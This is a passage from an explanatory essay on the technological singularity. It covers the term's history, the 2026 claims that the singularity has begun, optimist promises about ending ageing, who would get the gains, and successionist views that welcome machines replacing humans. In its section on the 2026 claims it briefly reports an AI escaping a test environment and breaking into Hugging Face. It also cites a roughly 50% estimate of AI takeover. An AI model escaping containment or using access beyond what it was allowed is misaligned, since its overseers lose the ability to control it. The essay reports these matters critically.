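# Would a Technological Singularity Be Good, Bad or Unavoidable?

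## What the singularity is, and three ways of judging it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change beyond human prediction or control. The intelligence could belong to machines, to people who have enhanced their minds with technology, or to some mixture of the two. Most accounts involve superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Some people think a singularity would be the best thing ever to happen, others think it would be a catastrophe or an evil, and many say mainly that it is probably coming, whatever anyone thinks of it.

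People disagree about the singularity partly because writers have used the word for several different events over some seventy years. A person can reasonably welcome one of these events and dread another.

### How one word came to name several events

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops giving a sensible value, as 1/x does when x is zero. Physicists use the word for the place inside a black hole where their equations for space and time fail in a similar way. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future, compares a singularity to dividing by zero.

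The word "singularity" was first applied to human history in an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word. Nothing in the passage concerns thinking machines, and it directly follows von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science. Ulam describes a horizon beyond which change is so fast that present life is no longer a guide to what comes next.

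Seven years later, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

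Good argues that a machine could design a better machine, but this does not establish how much better it would be or how long the next step would take. If each generation adds half as much ability as the one before (10 units, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain never exceeds 20 units. If each generation instead adds a fifth more than the one before (10, 12, then 14.4), the total grows until something outside the process, such as the supply of chips, stops it. An explosion requires gains like those in the second case, and whether AI research produces them is an empirical question.

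Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the horizon to the mechanism. In a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, he likened the arrival of superhuman minds to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave a fuller account and made superhuman intelligence the essence of the event, whereas von Neumann, he noted, seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them. He compared the break to the gap between animals and humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, because each solution has to be tested on living creatures. Humans can run the test in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would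 leave us roughly as far behind as we have left the animals.

Vinge listed four routes to that point. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the brain directly. He also distinguished two grades of superhumanity. A mind like ours that ran a million times faster, doing a year of thinking in about half a minute, would be only "weakly" superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind. He gave the example of a dog's mind, which might never reach a human insight even if it ran at very high speed for a thousand dog-years. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

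The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the word with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, and changed its emphasis again. He used it for a period when technological change becomes so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. A union of people with their machines is central to it. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level around 2029 and humans to effectively merge with computers around 2045.

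So "singularity" can mean a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, a chain of self-improving machines, or a merger of machines with people. The chain could run its course without a merger, and people could merge with computers gradually, without an intelligence explosion. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that the definitions also conflict, because Kurzweil extrapolates existing trends smoothly past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which is where Vinge said prediction fails.

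### The claims of 2026 that it has begun

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies started to speak of the singularity in the present tense. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives the timeline. On 20 May Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", and described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. On 22 July Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity". Three days later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said much the same on a podcast. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

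Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most careful version of the claim in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, quotes Vinge but asserts something milder than Vinge's event. By the singularity he means that AI drastically speeds up science and technology as a whole, so that humans struggle to keep up. His evidence includes AI-proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, laboratory equipment that AI can increasingly operate remotely, and the output of Anthropic's researchers, who write almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He expects great wealth and "potentially great peril".

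Musk went further on 22 November, writing, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Musk did not name the model he meant or give specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, agrees with Musk about the general direction but calls the proof "claimed". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours.

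Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, had replied to the July claims in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* by going through the definitions. He denies that humans have merged with machines, or that technology has passed beyond human control, since people can still switch it off. To apply Good's standard, he lists ten things that an AI that matched the best humans should be able to do, and judges that current systems manage at most two. He wrote this before the mathematics of the autumn, so the count may be out of date. He does not rule out superintelligence but thinks it unlikely this decade, and he calls Hassabis's "foothills" the safer word.

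Other sceptics attack the evidence from the break-ins. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed the Hugging Face episode on incompetence, because the engineers had not isolated the system properly. Brian Jackson, an industry analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that the models were pursuing a task that humans had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. Both points seem right as far as they go. An escape from a poorly isolated system is weak evidence of superintelligence, although it may be quite good evidence about how well companies isolate their systems.

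The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes a more basic objection from Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney. They say that human and machine abilities don't fall on a single scale, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This objection and LeCun's remark about driving both count heavily against Musk's announcement, since superintelligence by definition covers almost every field. They count less against an intelligence explosion, because a machine needs to be better than people at designing AI to start Good's chain, but doesn't need to be able to drive.

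The evidence on that narrower matter is mixed. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in the summer that the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. Humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. In early November METR, an independent research firm, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain benchmarks as a year before. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) adds that more computing power could not explain the change, and that the AI had become better at helping Anthropic to improve its models. This is one step in Good's chain, but people still control the process, and the estimate covers only one company's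 models.

Whether the singularity has begun therefore depends largely on whose definition is used. The claim is defensible in Clark's sense, a marked acceleration of research. Nobody had shown it in Good's or Vinge's sense by the end of November 2026, and Kurzweil's merger plainly had not happened. Altman's version is harder to test. His 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" described a gradual transition in which each new capability soon becomes routine, and Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that on this account any new capability could pass for a sign of arrival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, also in The Week, compares the situation to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the point of no return and everything looks as it did before. If he is right, the ordinary look of daily life is not evidence for or against the claim. Most of those who make the claim lead companies that sell the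 technology.

### Why the definition changes the verdict

In a merger, people alive now would continue in an altered form. Judging it means asking whether they would be better off, who could afford it, and whether they would still be themselves. Vinge was uneasy about the last two. He wrote that enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", and that a mind that grew for thousands of years might end up with little sympathy for the person it started as.

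A chain of machines that leaves humanity behind raises the separate questions of whether people keep any say over their lives, whether they survive, and, if they don't, whether the minds that come after them have any value. Wanting a merger because it might end ageing is no reason to welcome such machines, and someone who fears extinction by machines could still support improving human memory. People arguing about the singularity often switch between the two events, taking the benefits from the merger and the dangers from the machines.

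Few writers hold strictly that nothing can be known about what lies beyond the horizon. If that were true, neither optimists nor pessimists could support their claims. A novice playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict the moves but can predict who will win. Similarly, Vinge says that the old models must go but still sketches a worst case and a best one. The moral argument has to rely on broad forecasts of this kind.

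Clark's acceleration is the least exotic of these events. People remain in charge, at least at first, and we can judge it much as we judge other powerful technologies, by who gains from it and who misuses it.

### Good, bad, or coming regardless

Three groups recur in the debate. The first, transhumanists, hold that people may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits, including ageing and death. A transhumanist can want a longer life and a sharper mind without being interested in a singularity, though Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines is close to the transhumanist programme fully carried out.

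Singularitarians think a singularity is likely, and desirable if guided, and they work to bring it about safely. The word dates from 1991, when it meant only someone who believed in the concept. Yudkowsky wrote a statement of principles for the movement in 2000 and at first wanted to hasten the singularity. Within a year he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not by itself produce benevolence, and he turned to making AI safe.

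Neo-Luddites, who take their name from the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, oppose much modern technology because they believe it harms freedom, community and nature. They are loosely organized, with a violent fringe that includes the American mail bomber Theodore Kaczynski. The computer scientist Bill Joy, who asked researchers to give up certain lines of work as too dangerous, shares some of their fears but not their general hostility to technology.

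Whether a singularity would be good or catastrophic is a question about value, while the claim that it is probably unavoidable is a forecast. The forecast is that a singularity will come if it is possible, whatever people want, and this alone doesn't support either judgment of its value. Vinge thought that competition would defeat any attempt at prevention, but he allowed that a singularity might turn out to be impossible, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most researchers suppose. In that case, he expected hardware performance to level off, leading to a golden age that was also an end of progress.

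"Unavoidable" is also a stronger word than "likely", because an event can be very likely only because people are about to choose it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it starts to automate AI research. Yet in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that people should probably slow down now. He would put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Marcus says that greed is the main thing keeping people from switching the systems off. A large part of the dispute about inevitability is whether an outcome counts as avoidable if people could prevent it but for greed.

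A singularity could be avoidable or unavoidable, and good or bad. Each of these four combinations has someone who defends it or comes close to defending it.

| | It would be good | It would be bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoidable** | Good: human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early | Christiano: rushing brings a grave risk of takeover, so slow down |
| **Not avoidable** | Altman: it has already begun, and will be "hugely positive" | Vinge: if it can happen it will, and it could be "pretty bad" |

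Some of these views match the three judgments only loosely. Good did not discuss prevention, but his warning that survival depends on building the machine early would be pointless if it were certain to arrive on time. Altman says that the singularity is under way, but not that nobody could halt it. Vinge's "pretty bad" describes a possible outcome, which might include human extinction, but he could also imagine a benign one in which humans became their own successors.

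What people should do is a third question, and its answer depends on the other two. Christiano and Vinge fear similar things, but Christiano recommends slowing down because he thinks it could work. Vinge thought prevention was hopeless, so he looked instead to people's freedom to set the initial conditions, where a small push may affect how a singularity begins. His position is an early form of what can be called pragmatic inevitability, the view that a singularity will probably come whether people support or oppose it, so they should put their effort into preparing for it and steering it.

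## The case that it would be good for people

People who would welcome a singularity mostly want it for what it could do for human beings, such as curing their diseases, ending poverty and lengthening their lives. Their argument has three premises:

1. Intelligence has produced most of the past gains in human welfare.
2. Much more intelligence would produce much larger gains.
3. Those gains would reach people.

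The optimists therefore conclude that a singularity would be good. They also rely on a fourth premise, which they seldom state, that the gains would be good for the people who received them. A cure for cancer plainly would be, but it is less obvious that living for several centuries or as software would be. The argument also assumes that superintelligent machines would be benevolent or stay under control, which is disputed separately.

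The end of ageing is the boldest promise that optimists commonly make, and it depends on all four premises.

### What the optimists promise

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil described how exponential progress would bring about the merger he expects. Microscopic robots in the bloodstream would repair the body, and others would connect the brain to computers. He repeated the forecast in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter critical of Kurzweil, the science writer Adam Becker quotes him as saying that the merger will multiply people's effective intelligence a billionfold and that those alive to see it will live as long as they want.

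Kurzweil expects people to live very long lives by reaching "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress gives back a year of life for every year that passes, so a person's remaining years never run out. If progress gave back only half a year each year, a person with 20 years left would live for another 40, and at nine-tenths of a year they would live for another 200. Kurzweil told an audience in 2024 that diligent people would reach escape velocity by 2029. He has already missed at least one forecast on the subject. Becker reports that in 2009 Kurzweil claimed technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024.

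Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes more detailed promises, with more caveats. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (also the title of Becker's chapter) imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thinks it could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He expects it to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness, and double the human lifespan to about 150. People might then live long enough for further advances to keep extending their lives, although he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

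Altman (2025), in "The Gentle Singularity", argues that intelligence and energy have long been the two main limits on human progress, and that with plenty of both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. In his account, they would still love their families and swim in lakes. By July 2026 he was comparing the coming AI to a genie, as NDTV Profit's *A Genie That Can Grant Any Wish* (2026) reports. *Built for broad benefit*, which he wrote a month earlier with OpenAI's chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), sets a narrower aim. It promises a personal AI of human-level generality for everyone on Earth, but rejects automating everything as unfulfilling and dangerous.

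These men do not all promise the same event. Altman, unlike Kurzweil, expects only that some people will choose to "plug in". Amodei rejects the idea of a singularity that transforms the world within days. He also thinks that uploading minds into computers will probably take longer than the ten years he forecasts, so an objection to uploading does little to weaken his case.

### Why transhumanists count death as a harm

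Transhumanists hold that death and bodily limits are harms even though they are natural, and that people may choose to overcome them.

The usual defence of the first claim is that death harms people by depriving them of good life they would otherwise have had. The philosopher Thomas Nagel set out this account in his 1970 essay "Death". It explains why death at thirty is a tragedy, and it implies that death at any age is a harm if further life would have been worth living. Someone may reply that eighty years is the right length for a human life. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a test for such replies in 2006. They ask anyone who thinks that more of something would be bad whether less of it would be better. Someone who rejects both changes should explain why the present amount is best, since otherwise they may only be attached to what they are used to. A person could pass the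 test by saying, for example, that societies have built careers, families and inheritance around lives of about eighty years. But that is a reason to change the lifespan carefully, and it doesn't show that ageing is good.

The second claim is that people should be able to choose what they become, so nobody would have to live to 150. Amodei calls this "biological freedom".

Max More, a philosopher at the transhumanist Extropy Institute, drew a much stronger conclusion from these values. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he attacked Joy's proposal to give up research in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as unworkable and "ethically appalling". More accused Joy of reasoning like Pascal, who argued that people should bet on God because they would give up little by believing and might gain an eternity in heaven. More thought Joy's bet looked equally safe only because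 it ignored the billions who would go on suffering from diseases that the forbidden technologies might cure. He added that humanity was already undergoing a "serial extinction", one person at a time, through ageing and death.

More was right that holding back research has victims. People rarely count them, because nobody can name the patients whom abandoned research would have saved. But the comparison with extinction is weaker than it sounds, because when people die of old age, their children and projects usually outlast them, and extinction would end those too. The size of the loss also depends on whether the cures would have arrived. Researchers kept working in the three fields that More was defending, and a quarter of a century later people still age.

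More went further, writing that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because mere survival matters less to him than knowledge and growth. A person may reasonably risk their own life for knowledge and growth, but imposing that risk on people who would rather be safe is much harder to justify.

### Whether intelligence is what has been missing

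The first premise is partly true, as smallpox shows. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case came in 1977. Intelligence produced the vaccine, but the 180 years of work that followed also took money, organisation and governments willing to cooperate. A superintelligence might have found the vaccine centuries earlier and planned the vaccination campaign better, but it could not have made anyone pay for the campaign, at least not by means we would welcome.

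Amodei has evidence on the other side. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Small groups of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes, apparently because nobody clever enough had noticed the possibility.

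Past gains in life expectancy offer little support for a promise to end ageing. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei suggests that a second doubling would continue the trend. But most of the first doubling came from preventing early deaths. Suppose that a third of children die at the age of one and everybody else dies at 60. The average lifespan is then about 40. If those children also live to 60, the average rises to 60, although adults live no longer than before. Amodei admits that slowing ageing would take different methods. His biological evidence is better. Some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and some turtles live for 200 years. This makes a longer human life plausible but doesn't show how hard it would be to achieve.

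The optimists disagree about the second premise. In a February 2025 post, Altman wrote that an AI model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each tenfold increase in spending raises intelligence by the same amount. That alone would suggest diminishing returns, but he added, without giving any measurements, that the social and economic value of equal steps in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If each step multiplied value by ten, value would just keep pace with spending. On Altman's account the multiplier keeps rising, so there is no obvious point at which to stop investing.

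Amodei expects "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" instead. More pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes, and he thinks other factors will similarly limit what extra intelligence can do. He lists the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He therefore predicts that AI will speed up biology about tenfold, and doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year.

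Drug developers think even this is too fast. Amodei said in a November 2026 video for investors, before Anthropic's stock-market listing, that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Financial Express, *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*). *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects the responses. Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, thought it "not likely", because most of biology remains unmapped and randomised trials in people take so long. Eric Topol, a medical researcher who is optimistic about AI in health care, called it impossible. One commenter on X found that the 20 most recently approved drugs took a median of ten years, and a mean of 14, to get from a first human trial to approval. If that is typical, most drugs that have not yet entered trials will not be approved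 by Amodei's deadline, however quickly AI discovers them.

Amodei had already answered part of this in 2024. He argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. The statistics support this, since the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect size. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in nine months.

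The industry's other evidence is about existing tools. Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, reports that Vertex tested about 50 AI firms on some 10,000 compounds, and its chairman says none produced a working drug by itself. This is a good reason to distrust claims about what AI has done so far, but it is weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, which concerns an AI that designs and runs the experiments itself. Both sides also have some interest in the outcome, since Amodei was selling shares and the drug companies would not want to hear that a newcomer could do their work in a tenth of the time.

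Amodei's answer about trials mostly fails for ageing. A large effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs, but not the time they take to grow old. If a drug given at fifty adds decades of life, nobody will see most of the benefit for decades. Researchers could get around this with a biological marker, a measurement taken now that reliably predicts how long a person will live. Amodei says such markers are probably the most important thing missing. But to confirm that a marker predicts lifespan, researchers would have to wait to see how long animals, and preferably people, live. A person who is 75 now would not turn 150 until about 2101, so scientists might double the human lifespan within Amodei's five to ten years without knowing it, as he concedes in a footnote.

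There is a good case that AI of the kind Amodei describes would make medical progress much faster, but his dates are poorly supported. Ending ageing remains possible, but nobody has grounds to promise it to people alive today.

### Who would get the gains

The optimists are least confident about the third premise. In the same February 2025 post, Altman wrote that technology tends to improve health and prosperity on average, but that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) describes one remedy he suggested, a "compute budget" that would give everyone on Earth a share of AI computing power.

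Amodei points out that income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He calls income growth of 20% a year in the developing world a dream scenario. Ten years at that rate would raise $2,000 to about $12,400, still only a sixth of the present American figure.

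The usual reply to worries about access is that new technology starts expensive and becomes cheap. Mobile phones were once for the rich, and they spread across Africa through ordinary markets. Medicine also has a fairly good record, because most people want a drug that works. But a delay matters more for a treatment that prevents death than for a phone. If a treatment for ageing took twenty years to become cheap, people who couldn't afford it would die in the meantime.

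Cheap treatments would also not solve a deeper problem, which is that ordinary people could lose their bargaining power. They have secured a share of past gains partly because employers needed their work and governments needed their taxes and cooperation. Amodei expects that AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that most people can no longer contribute much to the economy. He thinks society will then need a new way to distribute income, but he is not sure what it should be. People might receive a great deal, but they would depend on whoever owned the machines to keep giving it.

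Altman has expressed this worry more vividly than most critics of the industry. In August 2026 he mocked AI leaders who in effect tell the public, "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts", and ask it to leave all the decisions to them. The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026) took Amodei to be the target and pointed out that Altman himself had held out the prospect of a cure for cancer a year earlier. In February 2026 Altman told a summit in New Delhi that nobody should accept "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer", according to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026).

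His own solution is to give everyone access to powerful AI. This would help, but people would not necessarily own the AI they use. A company that supplies a billion people with an assistant can raise the price, change what the assistant will do, or cut somebody off. Altman and Pachocki accept that the good outcome will not happen automatically, and they want public oversight and an international body to coordinate the leading AI projects. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy, since it is also useful for propaganda and surveillance.

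Ending ageing would make concentrated power more dangerous. Many dictatorships have weakened or ended when the dictator died. If rulers and the very rich stopped ageing, societies could no longer count on death to end their power. This isn't a good reason to let everyone else die, but societies would need other reliable ways to remove people from power before a treatment for ageing arrived.

The third premise is therefore better understood as a goal than a prediction. Whether the gains reach people depends on political choices that can't be settled in advance by machine intelligence, however advanced.

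### Meaning without limits

The environmental writer Bill McKibben argued in *Enough* (2003) that people could lose something essential even if the treatments worked and everybody got them. He was writing mainly about genetic engineering, and one of his examples is running. A marathon matters to a runner because it tests what she can do with the body she has. If her parents had paid for better muscles and more oxygen in her blood, she could not tell how much of the result was her own. McKibben feared the same for character and talent. He also thought that a life without death would lose much of its point, because people would no longer have to choose how to spend limited time.

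Amodei replies to a related worry, that nothing we do will matter once machines do it better. He points out that hardly anyone is the world's best at something, and that few people seem to mind. He enjoys cycling up a mountain even though others are faster. This is a fair answer about competition from machines, but McKibben's runner has a different complaint, that her own effort no longer explains how fast she is.

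Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) goes further into the problem than either. He imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do everything that people now do for a purpose. People would lose more than paid work. If a pill kept them fit, they would not need to exercise, and if machines looked after children better than parents could, parenthood would lose some of its practical point. Bostrom thinks that much of value would survive. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves challenges that count only if they meet them without help, as players of games already do. Some purposes would also remain because other people care who does a thing, as when a friend wants you, and not a machine, to remember her birthday.

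This seems a good answer to the claim that life would be empty, although some people would find invented challenges a poor substitute for being needed. It is a weaker answer to another of McKibben's points, about choice. Once some parents enhance their children, others will feel that they have to do the same or let their own children fall behind. The freedom to exceed one's limits, which transhumanists defend, could then turn into pressure to do so. Amodei recognizes part of this problem. He worries that people who refuse the new technologies might become an underclass, and he thinks it would be wrong to force anyone to use them.

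McKibben's argument is weakest on ageing. A person who stays healthy at 120 still has to choose whom to marry and which career to follow, because she can't spend the same time on two things. She would also still die eventually. If nobody aged and everyone had a one in a thousand chance of dying each year from accidents and other causes, people would live for about a thousand years on average. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually become unbearably dull, or else change a person so much that the life was no longer recognisably theirs. He may have been right about an endless life, but his argument gives nobody a reason to refuse another fifty years, particularly if they remain free to stop.

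### Whether the same person would survive

Williams's second possibility matters more if people try to escape ageing by leaving their bodies. Kurzweil thinks that a person is essentially a pattern. The atoms in a body change constantly while the person continues, as a river keeps its shape while the water flows. If he is right, a computer that ran the same pattern would contain the same person.

The main objection is that a copy of you may not be you. Suppose a machine scans your brain without harming it and starts an exact copy. The copy remembers your childhood and sincerely believes it is you, but you are still there. If you then die, it is hard to see how the copy has saved you. Kurzweil raised this problem himself in 2005 and contrasted it with a case in which doctors replace the brain one small part at a time, while the patient stays awake and never notices a break. It seems odd to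 say that she died at any particular step, yet the result might be identical to the copy.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we care too much about identity. He thought it matters instead that someone in the future has the right psychological connections to us, which a copy could have. Some people find this liberating, but others want to go on living themselves and take little comfort in knowing that someone very like them will exist. Philosophers have not settled the question, and it is not clear that any experiment could, because the copy would report that it had survived whichever view was true.

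A treatment that repaired the ageing body would avoid the question of whether a recreated person is the same person, since the same brain would carry on. This gives Amodei's version of the promise a considerable advantage over Kurzweil's. According to Becker, if Kurzweil dies before 2029, his fallback is for machines to scan his frozen corpse and recreate him. He hopes to do something similar for his father, who died in 1970, using DNA, 50 boxes of papers, and other people's memories. Kurzweil concedes that one could argue the result would not be his father. On that view, his father would gain nothing, though the result might still comfort Kurzweil.

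## The case that machine successors would be good in themselves

Kurzweil and Amodei want a future with people in it, but successionists think it could be good for more capable machine minds to replace humanity, even if no humans remained. They argue that the world is valuable because it contains intelligence, experience or complexity, regardless of which species has it. Machines could have far more of it than people do, so they think a world of machines could be better than ours, whether or not it benefits anyone alive now.

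It is unclear how many people believe that machine successors would be good in themselves. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says they are few but "positioned in stations of great influence", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a press essay from October 2025. Most writers linked with the view soften it by describing the machines as our children.

### The writers who welcome successors

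The image of machines as children comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people pass on two inheritances, their genes and their culture. Libraries and computers already hold much of the culture, but people still have to maintain it. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, they will be able to pass the culture on without us, and our DNA will be "out of a job". Moravec regarded this as a rescue as well as a defeat, because much of what a person learns now dies with them, while their genes usually survive in relatives. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he said that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

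The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, borrowed the image but described a different event. He expected people to replace their worn-out organs and then, piece by piece, their brains, until they had become machines. Nobody would have to die, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". More radically, he complained that only individuals matter in ethics as it stands, and wanted cultures and sciences to count too. If a science has value of its own, machines that continued it would preserve something valuable even after all human scientists had died.

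Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, expected people to fight over whether to build godlike machines, which he named "artilects". He called those who would build them "Cosmists" and those who would stop them, by force if necessary, "Terrans". De Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, asked whether a permanent ban might be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) wrote, "Deep down, I am a Cosmist." He also described a recurring nightmare in which artilects kill his descendants as vermin. He predicted that a war between the two camps would kill billions, but he got that number by extrapolating from the death tolls of past wars, which is a weak method.

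His main reason for siding with the Cosmists is what he calls the "Big Picture". Humans live for about 75 years near one of 200 billion stars in one of billions of galaxies, so on the cosmic scale they count for nothing. An immortal artilect could explore and understand the rest of the universe. But even an artilect as large as an asteroid would be tiny on that scale, so if cosmic scale makes humans insignificant, it makes artilects insignificant too. If artilects would be better than people, it must be because of what they would know, do or feel.

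Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is probably the most eminent scientist defending succession. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he forecasts that succession is inevitable and separately encourages people to feel good about it. He describes four great stages from "the point of view of the universe": stars, planets, life, and now designed things. Living creatures copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers could understand the minds they make and so could change them on purpose. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard these minds as offspring and be proud of them. He adds that he is open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", and that humanity's record, though perhaps the best there has been, is far from perfect.

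According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton told an audience in Singapore that the arrival of superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good". He conceded to Patel, however, that some forms of succession would be bad. His account of design also fits present AI poorly, because developers train their systems on huge amounts of data and can explain only part of what results. If understanding is what makes the fourth stage better than the third, today's AI has not reached the fourth.

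The effective accelerationists, or e/acc, are an online movement that began in 2022 and wants to speed up technology, particularly AI. In their founding tenets, which a commenter quotes under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023), they profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. They also argue that thermodynamics favours ever larger and cleverer civilizations, and that people should follow this "will of the universe". Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't show that the outcome is good, just as the tendency of heat to leak out of houses doesn't show that insulation is wrong.

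People disagree about whether e/acc is successionist. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) reads its aim as the replacement and extinction of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the founder, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos", would accept that outcome, but that perhaps 15% of self-described accelerationists would agree. Some commenters on Mowshowitz's post reply that the founder expects markets to keep AI friendly to people, and would count a world with less consciousness as a loss. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, written by a sympathiser, presents the movement as a revival of older transhumanist interests such as mind uploading and settling space. Probably most people who use the label have never considered a world without humans.

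Critics have mostly replied briefly. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, mentions in *AI: What If We Succeed?* that some people would like intelligent machines to have the planet instead of us, and says only that he disagrees and that "we could take a vote on that". In "The Memetics of AI Successionism" (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that the idea spreads because it turns the painful thought that AI may end humanity into a heroic or inevitable one. This may explain why the idea appeals to people who build AI, but it doesn't show that the idea is false, since people sometimes believe true things for comfort. Whether machine successors would be good depends on what they would be like and how they would arrive.

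### Successors with rich lives

Suppose that over several centuries people choose to have fewer and fewer children. The last humans die of old age, and the machines that survive them have lives at least as rich in thought, pleasure and affection as ours.

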